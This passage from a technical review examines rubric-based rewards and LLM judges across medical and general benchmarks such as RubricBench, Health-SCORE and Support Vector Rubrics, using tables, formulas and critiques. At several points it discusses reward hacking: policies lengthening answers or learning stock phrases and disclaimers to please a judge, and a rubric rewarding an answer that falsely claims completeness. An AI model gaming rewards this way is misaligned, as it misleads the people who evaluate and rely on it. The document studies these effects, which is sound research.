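Early stopping should have limited the damage, because Jayalath and colleagues tested the saved version of each policy that had the best validation score. If that score had come from a rubric like the test's, they would probably have picked a version of Llama that scored close to its starting level. The fall to 0.18 suggests that validation used the equivalence reward or something similar, and so didn't reveal the decline.

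But Gemma gained 4 points with the equivalence reward, the same as with the physicians' rubrics, so the judge must have accepted some of its answers, unless the length penalty alone produced the gain. The equivalence baseline therefore seems to have been a poor reward that failed completely only for Llama.

The comparison shows that the share of criteria an answer meets is a better training reward than one strict yes-or-no verdict, but not that a rubric beats an overall judgment of quality. Testing the second claim would require GPT-4o to rate each rollout from 1 to 10 against the same pseudo-reference. When Gunjal and colleagues ran such a comparison with outside references, the rubric was ahead by about 4 points, which is a more realistic estimate of its value than the 20-point difference with Llama.

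### Did the rubric control length and formatting?

Jayalath and colleagues argue that rubrics reduce the influence of length and style, but they don't report measuring either effect. They could test this by comparing the length and layout of answers before and after training, or by giving the judge differently formatted versions of the same answer.

Their training set-up gives a reason for doubt. They say they added the penalty on answers over 750 tokens to discourage length-based reward hacking, so they evidently didn't trust the rubric to prevent it. With the penalty, a 760-token answer that meets every criterion scores 0, the same as a shorter answer that meets none. If the trained policies did keep their answers reasonably short, the penalty would be enough to explain it.

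Extra text carries no penalty below 750 tokens, so a policy that starts with 300-token answers could more than double their length and might well earn a higher reward. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had two models answer 406 clinical scenarios with instructions to be concise, with no length instruction, and with instructions to be detailed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500, and both models' rubric-based scores rose. Some of the added material was probably useful, since a request for detail changes content as well as length.

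The three printed rubrics also favour inclusion, since 13 of their 14 criteria require an answer to contain something or handle it correctly. One rubric, for a tuberculosis report, rewards formatting directly by requiring a "structured diagnostic tests section with sub-sections". That is fair in this case because the physician had requested a layout.

The remaining criterion is an absence criterion, which requires the answer to include no unnecessary information. The user had asked for an extremely concise handoff note about a woman with a breast infection. Since the rubric writer never saw this request, it must have picked up the need for brevity from short rollouts. This is encouraging, but if all eight rollouts had been wordy, the pseudo-reference would probably have been wordy too, and the rubric might have required the padding.

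Rubric training can make answers shorter. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training with human-written rubrics reduced a model's average answer from 683 tokens to 425. The same figures for Compute as Teacher would show whether its rubrics make answers longer or shorter.

### The judge, the error bars and the size of the models

GPT-4o marked answers in both training and testing, which could inflate the scores, as in Rubrics as Rewards. Any inflation would distort the gain over the untrained model more than the comparison between self-proposed and physicians' rubrics, because both of the policies in that comparison trained with GPT-4o. One of Liu, Harrington and colleagues' policies scored 3.1 points lower when the judge changed, and Qwen's whole gain here is 4 points.

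Jayalath and colleagues also tried judges of different sizes. They used a different model to evaluate those results, so the scores can't be compared with the 0.38 or 0.43 above.

The error bars cover only the choice of test questions. Liu, Harrington and colleagues report an interval of about 2 points either way for 1,000 prompts. With 500 prompts it would widen to about 2.8 points, and for the difference between two policies to 4 points. By this rough standard, Gemma's 4-point lead over the physicians' rubrics is borderline, and Llama's 2-point deficit is well within the margin of error. Jayalath and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent samples. Because both policies answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise.

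A later experiment also measures the variation between training runs, and it uses a test judge from an unrelated family. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B three times with each method. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, marked the training answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the test. The table gives average scores on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, with the standard deviation across runs:

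| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 0.1 |
| Fixed rubrics written by the frozen starting model | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed rubrics plus criteria that the policy adds during training | 45.1 ± 0.7 | 46.9 ± 0.8 |

This is better evidence that a model's own rubrics can improve its answers. The gains from fixed rubrics, 4.7 and 6.5 points, are far larger than the variation between runs, and they can't come from learning the test judge's biases. The larger model also gained more. But at 14 billion parameters it is still small by current standards, and a stronger model may already meet most of the criteria in its own rubric.

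The method in the last row resembles Compute as Teacher because the policy's current rollouts shape the criteria. The policy reads eight of its answers, proposes new criteria, and earns a reward for those that distinguish between the answers. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that contain factual errors or make unsupported demands. This check targets the kind of fault in the stroke rubric, though the frozen copy may miss the same errors as the policy. The system also drops criteria once every answer meets them. Guan and colleagues penalised long outputs too, so their results don't show that rubrics control length either.

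It is also unclear how far Compute as Teacher is self-supervised, because the judge, GPT-4o, is a much stronger model than the policies. Its marks carry information about medicine even when the criteria don't. For example, GPT-4o may have to use its own knowledge to decide whether an answer "correctly identifies the assessment".

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) show that a model can improve without a stronger judge. They had a frozen copy of the starting model compare pairs of rollouts on one criterion at a time, and added a new criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion got half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. They report a 14.6% improvement on HealthBench over the starting model, more than they got with rubrics specific to each question. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, which may be why the small judge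 was good enough. Their method differs from Compute as Teacher in several ways, so we can't use their result to work out how much of Compute as Teacher's gain came from GPT-4o.

### What it means to match physicians' rubrics

In their lay summary for ICML 2026, Jayalath and colleagues say that their models match the quality of training with physicians' checklists. In the abstract, they say more cautiously that the method "competes with" learning from physicians' annotations. The three results fit the more cautious claim. They show no consistent difference, but there is only one comparison per model and the uncertainty is several points, so a real difference of 2 or 3 points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

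Physicians also wrote the test criteria, which should have given the physicians' rubrics an advantage. It is therefore impressive that rubrics written without physicians did equally well.

But the physicians' rubrics may not have been tested fairly. Jayalath and colleagues don't explain how they turned the point values and negative criteria into a training reward. If they ignored the points, a criterion about calling for emergency help counted no more than one about a minor detail. If they also counted every "yes" as a success, the reward encouraged the faults that the negative criteria were meant to penalize. Gemma did no better with the physicians' rubrics than with the crude equivalence test, which is some reason to suspect a scoring problem.

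Physicians' criteria may also be harder for a small model to learn from. If a criterion requires a specific dose of clotting factor and the policy never gets the dose right, all eight rollouts fail and the criterion contributes nothing to the update. A self-proposed criterion comes from something that at least one rollout probably said, so some rollouts are likely to pass and others to fail. This would give self-proposed rubrics an advantage in training even if they contained less medical knowledge. But the policy would then become more consistent at what it already gets right some of the time, and would never learn the dose. A stronger policy that sometimes got the dose right might gain more from the physicians' rubrics.

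Two policies can both average 0.43 even if one is better at emergency referrals and the other at explaining lifestyle changes. The score measures how many of the physicians' criteria that define the test an answer meets, weighted by points and as graded by GPT-4o. Physicians who compared the two policies' answers blind might still prefer one.

Other evidence suggests that expert input improves rubrics. In *ClinAlign*, rubrics edited by physicians led to better policies than the automatic drafts, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench. On *RubricBench* (2026), which tests whether rubrics help a judge choose the better of two answers, sampling more rubrics from a model didn't close the gap to human-written ones. These findings are consistent with a draw on HealthBench, because a rubric used to train a small policy only has to rank eight answers from the same model correctly more often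 than not, which it can do while missing requirements that a physician would consider essential.

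## RubricBench: model-written and human rubrics on misleading answer pairs

Compute as Teacher compared rubrics by the policies trained with them, but many other things also affect how a policy performs. *RubricBench*, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, tests rubrics more directly. It gives a judge a rubric and two finished answers, and counts how often the judge picks the better one across 1,147 difficult pairs.

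Researchers at City University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions took the pairs from three existing collections, HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, and released the benchmark in March. They kept a pair if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to your grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has more polished formatting or sounds more confident.
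- The reasoning is flawed. Judge models wrote out evaluations, and the researchers kept pairs that showed at least two kinds of error, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

Chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding and science about 24% each, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%.

Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics from the prompts, without seeing either answer. For each prompt, two people wrote separate lists, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only criteria that both supported. The final rubrics have 2 to 10 yes-or-no items, and most have 4 to 6. A rubric may include requirements the prompt never mentions, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

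### Accuracy with and without a rubric

Each judge chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
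| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with its own. DeepSeek gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but the other six judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5.

The selection of pairs partly explains the low scores without a rubric. Always choosing the answer that DeepSeek rejected would score 61.2%, more than any judge in the table scored with its own rubric. DeepSeek can evidently tell the answers apart, but the signs of quality it relies on tend to favor the worse answer in these pairs. The researchers may even have selected directly for judges' failures, if the reasoning errors they looked for were the judges' own, but the paper's description is unclear on this.

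How the pairs were selected doesn't explain the gap between generated and human rubrics as easily, because both kinds of rubric were tested on the same pairs. But a careful human writer can add the most when a prompt has unstated requirements, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday questions.

When Sun, Li and colleagues reran the test in June (*Support Vector Rubrics*, 2026), the benefit of self-generated rubrics disappeared. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, compared with 40.2% in the original test, although the prompt was almost the same. Five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with their own rubrics, which helped two judges and hurt three. GPT-5.4, tested separately, scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Human rubrics still helped, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them, close to the original 84.7%.

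A small study with people also suggests that the rubric matters more than who applies it. Two people judged 100 of the pairs:

| Who judged | Human rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People following the model-written rubrics did far worse than Gemini following the human-written ones. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the model-written rubrics misled them or just failed to help.

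The gap between model-written and human rubrics was widest on safety pairs, where Gemini-3-Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. In one example, the user requests fetishistic writing about a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the generated one requires the requested details. But safety pairs are only 7% of the benchmark, so they account for about 4.6 points of Gemini-3-Flash's 27-point gap.

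### What the generated criteria miss

To find out what was wrong with generated rubrics, the researchers compared them item by item with the human ones. They tested five published methods of prompting a model to write a checklist. They measured recall, the share of human criteria that the generated rubric also contains, and the mismatch rate, the share of generated criteria with no human counterpart.

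| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

Even the longest rubrics missed about half of what the annotators considered essential. CheckEval had the highest recall, possibly because it starts from general headings that people wrote.

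*RubricBench* calls the mismatch rate a "hallucination rate", which is too strong because a criterion can count as a hallucination when it is valid but missing from the human list, or when it is broader than the human version. For example, "Is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match "Does it mention concept X?" The two annotators' separate lists presumably had mismatches too, since the reviewer removed items that only one of them supported. Comparing those lists would have given a human baseline, but the paper doesn't report one.

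Another result in the paper suggests that most of the unmatched criteria are reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave a 1 to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The generated criteria did worse, but 17.9% is far below the mismatch rates of around 70%. The low recall is better evidence of a problem, because a judge can't enforce a requirement that its rubric leaves out.

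### When the rubric rewards the misleading answer

One missing requirement can reverse the verdict. In one pair, the user wants generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". No short program can do this, because the two systems don't support all the same operations. The two rubrics treat the request differently:

| Topic | Human rubric | Generated rubric |
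|---|---|---|
| "All the cases" | The answer must admit that this is unrealistic | The answer must deliver it |
| Scope | The answer must say which queries it supports and which it excludes | No requirement |
| Code | The code must implement the supported queries | The code must use particular libraries and design patterns, which the user never requested |

Answer A is a partial converter that claims to handle every case. Answer B explains that handling every case isn't feasible and offers to convert a limited set of queries. B wins under the human rubric because it is honest about its limits. A passes as a complete implementation under the generated rubric, while B fails as incomplete.

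The technical criteria probably didn't decide this verdict. Answer A uses regular expressions, a way of matching patterns in text, so it would presumably fail a criterion that requires the library JSqlParser. The generated rubric favours A because the rubric treats the user's impossible demand as a literal requirement, and a judge that accepts A's claim will mark the demand as met.

The same thing can happen when a question leaves out information. One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. At 3% a year, 120,000 would grow to about 291,000, and at 5% to about 519,000. The human rubric requires a request for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer calculated at an assumed 3% and penalises a request for the rate. Some users might prefer a calculation with a stated assumption, so the human rubric is debatable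 here.

### Why more criteria did not close the gap

Sampling more criteria to catch overlooked requirements didn't improve accuracy in *RubricBench*. Going from 4 samples to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57%. Having the model revise its rubric didn't help either. Over two rounds, GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.2%.

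More human criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two items drawn at random from the human rubric, well above any result with a self-generated rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

A formula from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, helps explain the difference. Suppose a judge adds up $m$ equally weighted criteria, each of which tends to favour the better answer. Under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of picking the wrong answer is at most

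$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two criteria. The last fraction works like a count of independent criteria. If the errors are unrelated, 32 criteria count as 32. If their correlation is 0.5, four criteria count as 1.6 and thirty-two as only 1.94. The total can never reach 2.

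Criteria from one model probably share errors. If the model wrongly treats "all the cases" as a demand to be met, most of its samples will contain that error. An occasional sample may contain the right requirement, but that one criterion has to outweigh many others. The formula also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average. Adding criteria that favour the worse one makes the judge less accurate.

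### Mistakes judges make with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the best judges stopped near 85%. The researchers describe four kinds of mistake, though they don't count how often each occurs:

- **Ignoring an essential item.** One rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B for its better explanation.
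- **Giving items the wrong importance.** Another rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that neither answer named one, then chose the answer that met four of the five items.
- **Inventing a tie-breaker.** Two answers about drinking water met every item, so the judge chose one for promoting healthier habits, which the rubric didn't mention.
- **Failing to reject bad answers.** On the SQL task, the judge chose a program mainly because it compiled, although its conversion logic consisted only of comments.

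In these tests, the judge marks each item but gives the overall verdict itself. Adding up the marks by a fixed formula would have counted the missing function against answer B. It wouldn't have helped in the quarterback example, because a plain sum also favours the answer that meets four items out of five.

The last mistake also complicates the earlier SQL example, where answer B was the honest one with working code. Here, B is the program whose logic is only comments. Unless the two accounts concern different answers, the choice between A and B was less clear than it seemed in the first account.

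Some of the remaining errors don't come from the judge. Sun and colleagues examined 42 pairs that their judge got wrong both with the human rubrics and with their own method. They attributed 18 to differences in taste and 19 to criteria the judge couldn't apply, such as one that required checking a chemistry calculation. In the other 5, the dataset had probably labelled the wrong answer as better.

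### Letting the rubric writer see sample answers

Neither the model judges nor the human annotators in *RubricBench* had a reference answer when they wrote their rubrics. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it may understate how well a model can write rubrics when given more information.

Shen and colleagues at Meta had already tested the effect of sample answers in February. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both to write rubrics and to judge answers. They ran the tests on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and on PPE, which contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

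| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama on JudgeBench | Llama on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 12.7 points, which the paper rounds to 13. They also lowered accuracy in the other three columns. Some scores are below 50%, which is surprising, and ties may be one reason. If both answers meet every vague criterion, their totals are equal, and a tie may count as an error. For example, if 30% of pairs tied and counted as errors, a judge that got 61% of the rest right would score about 43%.

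Sample answers recovered most of the lost performance. But only GPT-4o on JudgeBench then did better than with no rubric, so seeing examples wasn't enough by itself.

Recursive decomposition goes further by splitting criteria that are too easy to meet. The writer drafts about seven criteria based on eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the writer breaks it into narrower ones. "Explains the treatment", for example, might become separate items on the dose, the timing and the side effects. The method discards duplicates and any criteria that favour an answer from the small Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, usually with about 20 criteria, and gives less weight to those that tend to agree with one another.

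Much of the gain on JudgeBench depends on which model wrote the sample answers. GPT-4o scored 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini, 72.4% with Gemini's alone, and 62.3% with only its own. Most of these questions have correct answers, so Gemini's samples may simply have given GPT-4o the solution, much as reference answers would.

The method did not close the gap on *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues tested it with GPT-OSS-120B, and it scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for ordinary self-generated rubrics. The test isn't definitive, because they had to rebuild the method without the original code and were promoting a rival method. But the result makes sense, because if all eight sample answers try to convert every SQL query, none of them will suggest that a good answer should admit this is impossible.

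Filtering out criteria that favour the weaker model could also remove useful ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes prefer caution or brevity, even from a weaker model. For example, if GPT-4o's answer is wordier than Llama's, the filter may discard a criterion that penalises padding.

Shen and colleagues also used these rubrics to train small policies on 4,000 everyday prompts. They then tested them on BiGGen Bench, which has its own criteria for each prompt:

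| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| Holistic preferences | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| Rubrics written with sample answers | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| Recursive decomposition | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The ordinary rubrics were less than a point better than holistic preferences, a difference that could easily be noise. Recursive decomposition did better, but the test was also rubric-based. The paper's headline gain in reward, up to 160%, is less informative because each method's reward was measured with a different rubric.

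### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

A model can also learn which criteria work from pairs where the better answer is known. Support Vector Rubrics builds a bank of 1,024 criteria this way. Sun and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-120B a preferred and a rejected answer and had it write criteria that only the preferred one met well. They repeated this for pairs that the system still got wrong or barely got right. They also added bad answers that the model wrote to look plausible.

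For a new prompt, the system picks six criteria from the bank. The judge compares the two answers on each, and the system adds up the results:

$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to prompt $x$, $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's comparison of the two answers on that criterion. If only the first answer passes, $z_i$ is 1, plus 0.25 if the judge also considers that answer better on the criterion. Suppose $z_i$ is 1.25 on a criterion with a combined weight of 0.6. On another criterion, with a combined weight of 0.4, both answers pass but the judge considers the second answer better, so $z_i$ is −0.25. The total is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, so the first answer wins.

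This system scored 82.8% on *RubricBench*, almost level with the 83.1% for human rubrics and far above the 59.0% for self-generated ones. Even so, several details suggest that models cannot yet write criteria as good as people's.

The system learned from about 36,600 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3, which is also one of the benchmark's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the test, but the system could still learn the preferences of the people who labelled both sets, an advantage the human rubric writers didn't have.

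The system's accuracy also depends on the weights far more than we'd expect if it came from the criteria. It fell to 64.3% with equal weights but was still 81.5% with only the top criterion. Nearly half the pairs are about coding or science, but criteria for those subjects made up only 34 of 45,693 recorded selections. The system still scored over 82% on both subjects. It's hard to see how it could judge so many technical answers using general criteria, so the result needs an independent check.

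The system had almost no advantage on other benchmarks, averaging 87.2% across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. These benchmarks leave less room for improvement, but the learned criteria did avoid the drop caused by self-generated rubrics, which lowered the average to 78.5%.

The learned criteria matched the human rubrics' accuracy but led to a different choice on 26.8% of the pairs in *RubricBench*, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet. The human rubric gave credit for complete information and so rewarded padding, favouring a 482-character reply that included unrequested topics. The learned criteria favoured the 244-character reply that did what the user asked, which the dataset labels as the better one.

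### Teaching the judge to reject a bad rubric

A judge could also learn to ignore rubrics that would mislead it. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first checked how much self-generated rubrics affect two small judges, using 300 RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. GPT-5 rated the rubrics as good or bad.

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
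| Random self-generated | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

On average, the judge's own rubrics made little difference, because the effects of good and bad ones roughly cancelled out. The gap between good and bad rubrics is somewhat exaggerated, since GPT-5 rated them partly on whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A rubric could therefore get a high rating because it favoured the answer already marked as correct.

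C2 trains a rubric writer and a judge from this kind of contrast. For each labelled pair, the starting model writes 16 rubrics and judges the answers with each. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a 60% chance without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model would still choose correctly. The rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to recognise misleading ones. When the judge finds a misleading rubric, it judges the answers again without it.

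This made Qwen3-8B much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary trained judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell only from 76% to 70%. Over four benchmarks, C2 averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained without rubrics, and matched the result with rubrics from a model four times as large. Tulu3-8B also improved, from 55.0% to 58.3%, but it reached 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics, which suggests that a weak model can't learn everything it needs by sorting its own suggestions.

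### Did rubrics reduce the pull of length and formatting?

*RubricBench* includes many pairs in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted, but the March paper and its appendices don't report results for those pairs separately. The prompts with and without rubrics both include an instruction to ignore length, but only the rubric prompt includes one to ignore formatting. The 26-point average gain from using human rather than self-generated rubrics therefore shows that better criteria help on difficult pairs, but not how much of the gain comes from resisting length or formatting bias.

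RM-Bench offers a better test, because it varies style separately from correctness. In its easy tier, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard tier the wrong answer does. A judge unaffected by style should do equally well on both. The results from Sun and colleagues, all with GPT-OSS-120B, show how far each method falls short:

| Rubric | Easy tier | Hard tier | Difference (points) |
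|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 81.8% | 12.1 |
| Self-generated | 79.2% | 68.1% | 11.1 |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 96.2% | 83.9% | 12.3 |

The difference is almost the same in every row. The learned criteria made the judge slightly more accurate in both tiers, and the self-generated ones made it much less accurate, but neither reduced the effect of style much. Sun and colleagues didn't test human rubrics here, so the result doesn't show whether those would do better.

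## Generated rubrics compared with experts' in medicine, finance and research

Researchers test whether a generated rubric could replace an expert's in three ways, each of which measures something different. They match the two rubrics item by item to see whether they list the same criteria. They score one set of answers with both rubrics to see whether the rankings agree. They also train one copy of a model on each rubric and compare the results to see whether the generated one works as well in training.

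A generated rubric can do well on one test and poorly on another. Suppose a physician's rubric for a question about a feverish baby requires the correct dose of paracetamol, while a generated rubric only requires the answer to discuss the dose. The two criteria match in topic, but the generated one gives the same credit to a correct dose and a dangerous one. The choice of test may also explain why *Compute as Teacher* found self-proposed rubrics about as good as physicians' for training, while *RubricBench* found human rubrics far better for choosing between two answers.

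### Matching physicians' criteria

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested how closely Qwen3-14B, a small open model, could match the physicians' rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations. An even smaller model rated how similar each generated criterion was to each of the physicians' criteria. With $c_1,\dots,c_m$ as the physicians' criteria, $\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_n$ as the generated ones and $s$ as the similarity from 0 to 1, the measure is

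$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s(\hat c_j,c_i),\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s(c_i,\hat c_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the average best match for the generated criteria, so it falls when the model adds requirements that the physicians didn't have. $R$ is the average best match for the physicians' criteria, so it falls when the model leaves something out. $F_1$ combines the two. The table also gives an $F_1$ based on shared words instead of meaning.

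| How the model produced its rubrics | Similarity in meaning | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Shown physicians' rubrics for 20 random questions | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Shown physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Shown rubrics for 20 similar questions, reasoning switched off | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned on physicians' rubrics, reasoning switched off | 0.48 | 0.31 |

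Examples helped, but choosing them from similar questions rather than at random added only 0.01 when reasoning was on in both cases. Fine-tuning brought the rubrics' wording closer to the physicians' but moved their meaning further away. We can't tell how good 0.57 is, because Dhole didn't compare two physicians' rubrics for the same conversation.

In one conversation that shows what the model missed, the user is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications.

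| Physicians' criteria | Rubric from instructions alone | Rubric with retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange urgent transfer with the staff | Included | Included, in four overlapping criteria |
| If the umbilical cord comes out first, raise the hips and don't push it back | Missing | Missing |
| For heavy bleeding after the birth, massage the uterus and apply cold packs | Missing | Missing |
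| Penalty for manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on herself | General warning about treatment that needs unavailable equipment | General warning about unsafe treatment |

Both generated rubrics have sensible criteria for when to seek help, but they contain almost none of the first aid. Dhole also criticises the second for repeating the need for a transfer, which gives that idea too much weight, but the physicians' rubric repeats it too. An answer that never mentions a transfer would lose at least half of the points under either rubric.

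More seriously, five of the ten criteria in the rubric generated from instructions alone describe good behaviour but carry negative points, such as −2 for "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". The positive criteria are worth 17 points and these five total −17, so an answer that met all ten would score 0. Errors like this probably explain why the physicians' own answers averaged −0.04 under such rubrics, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics. Random examples raised the average to 0.40, so the model may have partly learned from them how to assign points.

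Dhole also compared scores from the generated and physicians' rubrics across the 300 conversations. Their correlation was 0.43 with instructions alone and 0.55 with retrieved examples. Because each conversation had only one answer, this measures whether the rubrics agree about which conversations had good answers, not whether they would rank several answers to the same question alike.

A separate test did use two answers per question, and retrieved examples helped there too. A physician wrote one answer, and a model wrote the other by following rubrics for unrelated questions, so the model's answer was probably easy to reject. A developer choosing between two good medical models needs rubrics that can distinguish answers much closer in quality.

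### Training on 29 criteria condensed from physicians' rubrics

*Health-SCORE*, from Optum AI, tests substitutes for question-specific rubrics in model training. The researchers condensed the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as drafting clinical notes, into 29 reusable ones. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts then corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled the final list. For example, criteria about preserving a patient's details and not inventing laboratory results became one rule against making up clinical information.

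The 29 criteria therefore summarize physicians' work and are not an independent alternative to it. The researchers seem to have grouped the criteria from every conversation, including those they held out for testing. Two experts checked 500 of the groupings, which the researchers describe as 10% of the total, so there were about 5,000. The health data theme has 477 conversations with an average of about 10.5 criteria each, which also comes to about 5,000. The 29 criteria are too general to reveal much about any one conversation, but they do reflect what the test rewards.

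For each question, a model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones, about 11.5 on average. This step is necessary because some criteria suit few questions, such as one that requires the answer to "provide a combination therapy". Qwen3-8B scored 34.5% on the physicians' rubrics when the researchers used only the selected criteria, and 5.1% when they used all 29.

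By comparison, Qwen3-8B scored 32.1% with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and 27.8% with a single criterion about following instructions. Health-SCORE's lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics is only 2.4 points on a test set of fewer than 477 conversations, so it could be noise. The researchers call their results "competitive" with training on the physicians' full rubrics. Health-SCORE did best with both the 8-billion and the 32-billion-parameter model on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with its own expert rubrics, which is stronger evidence that its criteria are useful more widely.

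The researchers also measured length, which Rubrics as Rewards and Compute as Teacher did not report:

| Training rubric | Average answer (tokens) | Average reasoning before the answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 683 | 536 |
| Five fixed general criteria | 601 | 503 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 425 | 447 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 | 422 |

The choice of task may help explain the shorter answers, since a good clinical note is usually short. In one example, a user describes a child's ear infection and asks for the details to be rearranged as a standard note. Before training, Qwen3-32B suggested examination findings that the user never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, added advice about painkillers, and scored −0.25. After training, it wrote a few lines containing only the facts supplied and scored 0.82.

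Health-SCORE's tenth criterion penalises long, redundant or overly detailed answers. The researchers also put the selected criteria in the model's prompt during training, so the model was both told to be brief and rewarded for it. Instructions alone can have a large effect. Adding the criteria to GPT-5's prompt, without any training, raised its context-awareness score from 22.5% to 49.7%. To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers would need to train a model without showing it the criteria.

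The researchers warn that a model could write shorter answers and still take shortcuts, such as learning stock phrases, piling up disclaimers or concentrating on whatever the judge detects most easily. They recommend checking for these habits by hand. On the physicians' criteria, Qwen3-32B scored similarly for communication quality whichever rubric it trained on, so there is little sign that brevity made its answers clearer.

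### Why naming the right topic is not enough in finance

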